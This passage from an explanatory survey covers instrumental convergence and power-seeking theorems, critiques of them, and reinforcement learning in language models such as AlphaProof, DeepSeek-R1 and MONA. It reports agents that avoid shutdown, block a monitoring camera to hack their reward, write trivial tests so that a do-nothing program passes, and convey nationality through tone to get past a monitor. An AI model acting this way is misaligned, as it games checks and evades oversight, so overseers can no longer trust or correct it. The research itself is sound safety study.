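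When ACCEL had to estimate regret, it did worse on the key task than ordinary training. The estimate treated the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze as the best possible return. In a maze with only three chests, an agent that wastes time on keys rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate understates how much better the agent could have done. The adversary is then unlikely to select the mazes that would correct the agent.

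The theorem also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into one with many keys, so ACCEL could not help if training contained no such mazes. A version with unrestricted edits could create them itself.

Training on a new task does not always remove an old preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents with PPO to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. Most agents trained in two stages, each with a different target. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first target, even when those features no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's new feature much less. Unlike keys, these objects gave reward directly. The second-stage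 mazes also contained only the new target, so preferring the old one never reduced the agents' reward.

### Whether larger systems would make the same mistake

All of these maze agents used small networks trained for one kind of game. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the key collector as part of a wider case against arguments that AI systems will seek power. He accepts that a simple agent may learn to pursue keys for their own sake, but objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on "very simple systems". He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He argues that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. When he described this strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reply rejected it as inefficient because the game rewards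 opened chests.

The experiments support Thorstad's point about varied training. In each game, agents stopped making the mistake once they had seen enough situations where the old rule failed. But his GPT-4o test measured whether a model can describe the right strategy, not whether a model trained to play the game would follow it.

A larger model has made a comparable mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values. In each example, the model prompted the user for both values before answering. The instructions told it to give the answer once it had all the values. When it was then given problems with no unknowns, it still prompted the user unnecessarily, for example for the value of 6 when told to add 6 and 2.

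Gopher shows that size and broad training don't always stop a model from keeping a habit that is no longer useful. But Gopher is much older than GPT-4o, and it learned the habit from examples in its prompt, not from rewards. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. A more direct test of Thorstad's claim would be to train a language model with rewards on mazes where keys are scarce, then count the spare keys it collects when keys are plentiful.

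## Power defined as average optimal value: the theorems and their critics

The key collector valued keys because one reward had made them useful in its training mazes, but some resources and positions are useful for many different rewards. Money helps someone travel or build a hospital. Being in a prison cell helps with almost nothing. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a formula and proves that in many environments most reward functions favour positions that keep options open. The result gives a mathematical form to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

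### The formula

Suppose every state has a reward, and a reward function R lists them all. For a state s and a discount factor γ, POWER is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ v∗_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here v∗_R(s) is the optimal value of s when the reward function is R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The optimal value measures how well the agent could pursue one goal from s, and the average extends this to many goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The remaining rewards start one step later, so dividing by γ removes one step of discounting. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

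### Three end states against one

Suppose an agent must choose between two positions. One is a hub from which it can move to any of three end states, A, B or C. The other leads only to a fourth end state, D. The agent stays in an end state forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The four rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The best policy from the hub is to move to the end state with the largest reward, M. The discounted rewards after the hub's own add up to γM + γ²M + … = γM/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M. The largest of three rewards is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³. M therefore averages 3/4, which is the hub's POWER. The alternative's POWER is the average of a single reward, 1/2.

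As γ approaches 1, the end state's reward outweighs anything the agent collects on the way, so the hub is better whenever M is larger than D's reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the largest reward, so the hub is better in three quarters of the reward draws.

For the other quarter of reward functions, an exact value function ranks the alternative higher. If A, B and C give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 while D gives 0.9, an agent with that reward function should choose D and give up the hub's extra options. The hub has more POWER only because POWER averages over reward functions that this agent doesn't have.

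### The symmetry argument

The hub's advantage doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. The largest goes to D in 6 of these orders and to one of the hub's end states in the other 18. Each order that favours D can be turned into three that favour the hub by swapping D's reward with that of A, B or C.

Turner and colleagues generalise this swap. They consider two states where, after relabelling some states, every future available from the first is also available from the second, which may offer more. Then, for any distribution of rewards, the number of rearrangements in which the second state has more POWER than the first is at least the number in which it has less. A similar theorem covers which action is optimal. Both theorems hold at every discount factor, but they require an exact symmetry that few environments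 have.

When γ equals 1, only the long-run average reward matters, and the condition is easier to meet. The theorem then compares the sets of states or loops the agent can end up in. Models often represent shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if other end states are available. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings.

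Turner and colleagues use a counterexample to show that more POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. This is their answer to the possible objection that it is circular to define POWER by optimal value and then find that optimal policies seek it. In the counterexample, one route leads to a state with access to three end states, which has a POWER of 3/4, and the other leads to a state with access to only two of those three, which has a POWER of 2/3. The first route is optimal for only a third of reward draws, because it is a detour whenever the best end state can be reached by both routes.

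### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

The discount factor affects how often the hub is the better choice. Suppose the hub and the alternative also have rewards of their own, drawn from the same uniform distribution. An agent with γ = 0 compares only those two rewards and ignores the end states.

| Discount factor | Share of reward draws for which the hub is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
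| 0.5 | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.9% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% |

In this example, the discount factor changes what the agent should do, but POWER stays at 3/4 for the hub and 1/2 for the alternative.

The discount factor γ also limits how far an agent should go to keep its options open. Suppose the best end state beyond the hub gives a reward of 0.9 per step, D gives 0.6, and reaching the hub takes some extra steps without reward. The detour is worthwhile for up to 3 extra steps if γ is 0.9, 40 if it is 0.99, and 405 if it is 0.999. MuZero used 0.997 for Atari, which makes the limit 134 steps.

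In larger environments, the discount factor can change which states have the most POWER. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in grid mazes for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99, with each cell's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends, wherever they were in the maze. For a far-sighted agent, it was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. For example, the short-sighted agent had about equal POWER at two junctions, but the far-sighted agent had more at the one within 7 steps of every other cell. The other junction was at least 10 steps from the far corner.

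Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for the few central cells, though these calculations involved only one agent. Harris also states that an agent's POWER always increases as it becomes more far-sighted, but one of Turner and colleagues' examples contradicts this. In that example, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return after each visit. With uniformly distributed rewards, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it can spend at most half its time at the neighbour.

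### From an average to a single value estimate

A value estimate differs from POWER because it covers only one reward function. Suppose an agent in a maze is rewarded only in a dead end seven steps from the centre, where it receives 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the dead end has an optimal value of 100 and the centre about 93. The centre may have the most POWER in the maze, but a perfectly trained critic would rank the dead end higher. Harris expects an agent's POWER to rise as the agent moves towards a junction and fall as it heads for its goal, and proposes measuring POWER along the agent's path.

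The estimate also depends on what the agent can do. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy buys the winning ticket, so optimal value counts the player as able to win, although no real player knows which ticket to buy.

They construct a similar case in which a state on the left leads to two end states and one on the right leads to three. With uniform rewards, the left-hand state has a POWER of 2/3 and the right-hand state 3/4. However, to reach two of the three end states on the right, an agent must find one particular action for each among an astronomical number. An agent that never finds those actions can reach only one end state on the right, so the right-hand state is worth an average of 1/2 to it, less than the left-hand state.

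Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each reward with the best policy the agent knows. A critic trained on the agent's own behaviour reflects the agent's lack of skill, as in the two-door example, and the critic's errors also depend on which states appeared in training.

None of the studies discussed here compares a trained value network with POWER. Harris solved the grid mazes with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, and used the resulting optimal policies. The chess, Atari and robot studies examined trained networks but did not calculate POWER. The closest evidence is earlier work by Schaul, who trained a network on value functions for many goals. Turner and colleagues see the regularities it learned as a sign that some states are useful for many different rewards.

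In a maze small enough to solve exactly, researchers could train a separate critic for each of many reward functions, average the critics' outputs for every cell, and check whether the averages follow POWER. They could then compare each critic with the exact values for its own reward to see whether it overrates high-POWER cells. If critics did so consistently, they would have learned a general preference for keeping options open that is stronger than their own rewards justify.

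### Agents that don't optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They require only that it be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the game ends with the player caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises utility chooses the ghost in two of them and a fruit in four. The same counting applies to much simpler agents. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. Another picks an outcome at random, so it survives two times out of three. The tendency to choose a fruit doesn't hold for an agent that always chooses the ghost,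 because no setting changes its choice.

The theorem also strengthens the earlier result. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be changed in n non-overlapping ways that each lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. In the hub example, n is 3.

Because the theorem covers so many decision-makers, we can infer little from it about any one of them. A random agent survives more often only because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and it would make no special effort to avoid the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. A greedy agent, which considers only immediate reward, chooses something other than "down" under most reward functions only because there are four other actions.

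The 2019 paper noted that trained agents are rarely optimal but said its main conclusions would probably still apply to them. By 2022 Turner had a more basic doubt about using such theorems to predict what training produces. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli refers to his argument, from the dispute with Gwern, that reward doesn't necessarily become a trained agent's goal. If he is right, counting the reward functions for which seeking power is optimal doesn't directly show how many trained agents would seek it. Turner and Tadepalli still speculate that more useful training methods will be easier to retarget, and that such methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

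### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider which goals an agent might have after training. They assume that it learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many functions can meet this condition. In CoinRun, for example, one rewards reaching the coin and another rewards reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible functions at random.

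The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Suppose shutting down is optimal under one compatible reward function. Krakovna and Kramar swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent could visit repeatedly. Neither state occurred in training, so the new function still fits the training data. The agent could have collected the larger reward only once by shutting down, but it can now collect it many times by continuing, so continuing is better. If n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99% when there are 99 such states.

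The proof requires a discount factor high enough that the discounted number of visits to the repeatable state is greater than 1. Otherwise, the swap may not change the agent's choice. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.82. A higher discount factor brings more distant states into the count and raises the guaranteed share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown.

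Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions: rewards are never negative, there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Their shutdown state also gives its reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let an agent collect a terminal state's reward forever.

The random choice of a goal is the hardest assumption to accept. It makes the rewards of unfamiliar states unrelated to anything in training, but networks usually generalize from what they have learned. The CoinRun critic, for example, still predicted reward near the end wall when the coin was elsewhere. An agent's behavior when it could be shut down would therefore depend on which familiar situations the new one resembles. Still, the theorem shows that fitting the training data doesn't determine the agent's choice.

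### When power can rank the options

Philosophers have questioned whether power is useful for most goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that such agents, if rational, are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might remove options, for example by leaving fewer people to interact with. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

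Gallow also warns that the claim is trivial if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid this by defining power without reference to the agent's own goals. A position gives an agent access to certain prospects, or probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney compares positions by their prospects in four ways, and asks what an expected-utility maximiser with random goals would choose.

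| Position X gives more power than Y when | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's prospects and more | More often than Y |
| X extends Y's range of prospects in every direction | Almost certainly |
| X offers all of Y's prospects and more, after relabelling outcomes | At least as often as Y |
| X extends Y's range in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More often than Y |

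The hub has more power than the alternative in the sense of the third row. Survival usually counts as power in the sense of the first row, because a living agent can get roughly the same result as dying by doing nothing, and it has other prospects too. Free information also never removes a prospect, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by arguing that an agent may accept a risk to gain power. If X extends Y's prospects in every direction, any agent with real preferences will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach X.

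These comparisons leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can work for every distribution of random goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1 in 4, leaving the rest at 1 in 12 each. The table shows the chance of an outcome the agent likes.

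| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The two agents should choose different positions, so which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goals. Once someone chooses a distribution of rewards, POWER gives every state a number and can rank them all. The first position has more POWER if most agents are easy to please, and the second does if most are hard to please.

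The ranking is clear when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position offers it a better prospect. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI systems that could come close to absolute power than about those in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

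### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about power-seeking. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that agents would pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

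Turner and colleagues' theorems support the first claim for optimal agents with varied rewards. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity. Tarsney points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering pizza and each will accept any suggestion from another, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict becomes more likely when agents want different things and won't give way. In further grid-world experiments, Harris found that two agents with unrelated goals tended to compete for useful positions.

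Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the hub example, if the alternative leads to ten end states instead of one, each with an independent reward, it becomes the better choice in 77% of draws (10/13). But if the ten states differ only trivially and have the same reward, the figure stays at 25%. The result depends on whether the states differ in ways that matter to the agent. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues must either accept Dreamland as an easy solution to shutdown avoidance or give up counting as evidence of what agents will do.

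Thorstad's final objection concerns the rearranged rewards. A person deciding whether to help or rob an old lady has many ways to harm her, so most rearrangements of that person's values would favour harm. But this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit a crime. He expects capable agents trained in reasonable environments to be similarly unlikely to do harm.

Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer by counting only goals that fit the training data. But they still treat these goals as equally likely, which Thorstad disputes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

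The theorems explain why power would be useful under many goals, but how likely a trained agent is to pursue it depends on how training shapes its goals. The key collector gathered too many keys because of the mazes it was trained in, not because keys are useful under many reward functions.

### Long plans or one step at a time

Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI, which Thorstad uses as a leading example, depends on systems being both powerful and agentic, which on a natural reading means that they make plans to achieve their objectives and carry them out. Tarsney describes how a current system can do this by using a language model to turn a user's objective into a plan and update the plan as it receives feedback.

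The opposing view is that an agent with a good value estimate can seek power one step at a time. Tarsney doesn't argue for this view, but the agents in his model choose this way. At each fork, the agent takes the branch with the highest expected utility still available. Suppose the hub's end states give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and D gives 0.6. The agent compares 0.9 with 0.6 and moves to the hub, then compares the three end states and chooses the best. It only has to compare values twice, though an observer might describe its behavior as a plan to gain options and use them.

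With exact values, the stepwise agent behaves like a perfect long-range planner, so writing out a plan makes no difference. The two differ when the values are learned. A planner with an accurate model can discover a route to power that no one has tried. A critic can lead the agent there only if it has learned that such positions, or similar ones, are useful. AlphaZero could learn the value of material and mobility from millions of games, while KataGo had rarely encountered the loops that defeated it.

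Carlsmith's requirement therefore seems too strict for familiar resources, because a critic can learn to value them without planning how to use them. The requirement is more plausible when the route to power is unfamiliar and has many steps, as in a first attempt to avoid shutdown. Even then, generalisation could replace some planning, since a critic may apply what it learned about familiar resources to new ones, though perhaps wrongly.

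Lengthening the path to the hub would help show what drives an agent's choice. As the path gets longer, a random chooser will keep going there just as often. An agent with accurate values will stop once the detour loses more value than it gains, which happens after 40 steps in the example with γ = 0.99. An agent that overvalues open options will keep going to the hub beyond that point.

This test would not show whether the agent had an explicit plan, because an accurate planner and an accurate critic would stop at the same distance. Removing the external search would not be enough to rule out planning, because the Leela and Sokoban networks represented future moves internally even when they chose moves without it. Researchers would also need to examine the network's activations.

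## Language models: value estimates in proof search and reasoning training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can treat each token, or a longer step, as an action and train the model by reinforcement learning. Some of the resulting systems keep AlphaZero's combination of a policy, a learned value function and tree search, while others use no learned value function and no search. The choice depends largely on whether a program can check each step.

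### AlphaProof: counting the steps left in a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Its system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. A state lists the current assumptions and the goals still to be proved. An action is a tactic, a short command that changes this list.

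In AlphaProof, every tactic has a reward of −1, so a state's value is minus the number of tactics still needed. A proof that there are infinitely many primes might begin by defining p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This uses a tactic and proves nothing by itself, but it makes the rest of the proof possible. If the network rates the new state highly, that value is instrumental, like the value of an extra queen in chess.

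Some tactics split a goal into several independent subgoals. AlphaProof scores such a state by its longest branch, not by the total. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other needs eight, the value is −8. A split into two subgoals that need five tactics each scores better than a split into subgoals that need one and nine, which encourages the program to divide problems evenly.

The network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters that suggests tactics and estimates the value. The search uses a version of AlphaZero's formula, with the estimated number of steps converted to a score:

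Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1)

Here V(s, a) is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, counting tactic a itself. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1 and scores 1. With an illustrative γ of 0.95, a tactic with V = −4 scores 0.86 and one with V = −11 scores 0.60. When a state has several subgoals, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which favours the hardest one. This makes sense because a split is useless if any subgoal fails.

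AlphaZero uses its value estimate in place of searching the rest of the game. AlphaProof uses its estimate only to guide the search, since an estimate can't replace the unfinished part of a proof. It never commits to a tactic, but keeps extending a single tree until it finds a complete proof or runs out of time.

### Learning from proofs that worked

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. To get enough problems for reinforcement learning, they used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

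When a search succeeds, AlphaProof's network learns to predict the tactics in the proof and the number of steps that remained at each point. Failed attempts don't enter the training data, whereas AlphaZero also learns from lost games. AlphaProof's value estimate may therefore be unreliable at dead ends. These errors waste time, but Lean would reject any false proof.

AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's specialised processors. By the end, the system solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search, so training had replaced some of the search, as in Hex.

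More computation on each problem still helped. The table shows the share of problems solved from the Olympiad (without geometry) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The times are averages for a single chip.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
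| 500 days of further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added 10 to 12 percentage points. For the further training, a language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on them. This improved the network that guided the search, and AlphaProof then solved problems it had not solved in 12 hours of search. These scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the value estimate contributed and how much the suggested tactics did.

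At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of further training. AlphaProof failed on the other two, both combinatorics problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

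DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that reasons in ordinary text before it answers. Early in the project, the company DeepSeek tried two ways of judging intermediate steps and abandoned both, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

DeepSeek's researchers tried a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning better, and the scoring network needed retraining.

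The second was Monte Carlo tree search over tokens, guided by a value model. The researchers struggled to train a value model that could judge small steps. Without good value estimates, the search couldn't produce the repeated improvement that AlphaZero relies on.

Text also offers far more choices than chess. A typical chess position allows about 43,000 sequences of three moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and three tokens may be too few to express a complete thought.

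Lean removes several of these difficulties. A tactic is a clearly defined step, Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, and the remaining goals show what is left to prove. In ordinary text, a half-finished argument may contain an unnoticed error, and two differently worded arguments may be equally close to the answer. Still, one company's early failure doesn't rule out value models for general reasoning.

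### Comparing answers instead of predicting values

For its reasoning training, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO reinforces actions that do better than its critic predicted. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

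Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups, and attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to DeepSeek-R1's success.

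The group's mean estimates the value of only one state: how well the current model does when it starts from the question. A critic could also estimate the chance of success halfway through an answer and detect where that chance fell. GRPO applies the same Aᵢ to the whole answer, so a good step in a wrong answer becomes less likely, and a useless step in a correct answer becomes more likely. Over many answers, though, helpful steps should appear more often in the correct ones.

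*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports results for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a first version trained without a critic. Fixed rules rewarded only correct final answers and the required format, and the model generated 16 answers per question during training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Checking earned no reward of its own, but it became more common because it tended to occur in answers that ended correctly.

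### Putting search and value estimates back

Some later work has combined language models with tree search again. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds tree search to reasoning training to help the model explore solutions it would otherwise miss. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, which the paper reports as a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters. This result supports using search in training, but not necessarily using a learned value model, because a search can also score a branch by checking the finished answers it leads to.

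*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026), a small robotics study, tests a learned value estimate more directly. It builds on Octo, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. An earlier method used Octo's suggestions to guide a tree search but had no value estimate. Ren and colleagues left Octo unchanged and trained a small network, with about 2.4 million parameters, to predict success from Octo's internal activations.

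The training data came from Octo acting without search. If an attempt succeeded at step T, the target at step t was 0.99^(T−t), and if it failed, every target was 0. The search then added the predicted value of the next state to its usual score for each movement.

On five sets of simulated tasks, Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of attempts. With up to 10 minutes of search per attempt, the success rate was 87.4% both with and without the value estimate. With 30 minutes, it was 91.6% with the estimate and 88.4% without. Each figure covers 500 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 3.2-point difference at 30 minutes would be about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The largest gain was on one set of object-handling tasks, from 87% to 93%.

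Ren and colleagues examined failures on the three hardest tasks in that set to see why the estimate hadn't helped at 10 minutes. In 13 of 15 failures, the search ran out of time before the robot first moved. The predicted values there lay between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to favour any movement. The researchers attribute this to the distance from the goal. But the target for a guaranteed success 50 steps away would still be 0.61, so the network was probably also predicting that Octo would fail. A promising position would get a low value if Octo couldn't make use of it, as happened with the agent that looked through the window and then chose a door at random.

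The planner also had a perfect simulator, and the study had no control with a randomly initialised value network. The study is therefore only modest evidence that a value estimate helps, even when an existing model already contains useful information about success.

### Rewarding steps without their later consequences

In all these training methods, later success reinforces earlier steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested training without this reinforcement. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action earns little reward itself but makes a later hack possible.

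Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), chooses each action by

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Training on this sum is equivalent to setting γ to 0. In the POWER example, the hub is more likely than not to be the better choice only when γ is above 0. The agent can still take the future into account, but only through the overseer's approval.

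Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and a program that passes only those | Varied tests and a better program |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | A summary whose tone reveals nationality | A neutral summary |
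| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the first reward measured whether the tests were correct, not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to repeat one easy test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent received less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

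In the loan task, the correct answer in the artificial data always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored +1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's agent came close to this limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it. A second model penalised any mention of nationality but found almost none, because the ordinary agent conveyed it indirectly by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not.

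### A useful position in front of a camera

The box task most resembles the earlier examples of resources and open options. Each box that enters the hole adds 1 to the total reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Suppose pushing in one box takes 6 steps, for a total of 0.94, while blocking the camera first and then pushing in both boxes takes 20 steps, for a total of 1.80. If the first five steps block the camera, the position after them is worth 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, although the agent hasn't yet earned any reward for reaching it.

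The ordinary agent in this task computed its values by repeated Bellman updates, not with a neural network, so its high value for a blocked camera was correct for the reward it received. The reward itself was wrong, unlike in the case of the key collector, which gathered keys that could earn it nothing more.

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA an overseer whose approval came from the values of a policy that pushes in only one box. They varied how many future steps the agent optimised over, and longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. The agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task when it received no approval at all.

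Another version of the experiment used PPO and started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit and taught the agent to push in one box. This is the best evidence that the lack of later credit made the difference, because the agent was already using the hack, so MONA could not have worked simply by keeping the agent from discovering it.

### Where the overseer's judgement comes from

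MONA is a one-step planner that uses an overseer's judgement instead of a learned critic. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the optimal value of the next state. If the approval equals the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. One-step lookahead with exact values has the same guarantees.

The first result also means that a short horizon alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the box task, approval based on the optimal value of the flawed reward would favour blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in the loan task when they based approval on the result after a fixed copy of the model completed the decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries. MONA works only if approval reflects what the overseer thinks of a step, not the reward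 the step eventually produces.

Under MONA, the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why its first steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

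MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid longer ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a model may have learned to pursue goals in ways that its current training doesn't directly reward.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce multi-step strategies either. In a fourth environment, two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning auctions at very low prices. They tried this during training but eventually went back to bidding against each other. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the training setup was at fault and treat the result as inconclusive.

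### Useful positions without a critic

The box experiments show that carrying credit back from later rewards can create a preference for a useful position, and that removing this credit can remove the preference, but they don't show that such credit is the only source of these preferences. An overseer who approves of collecting resources would teach an agent to collect them, even with a horizon of one step. A language model may also bring preferences from its earlier training. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality and that this tendency affected what it tried.

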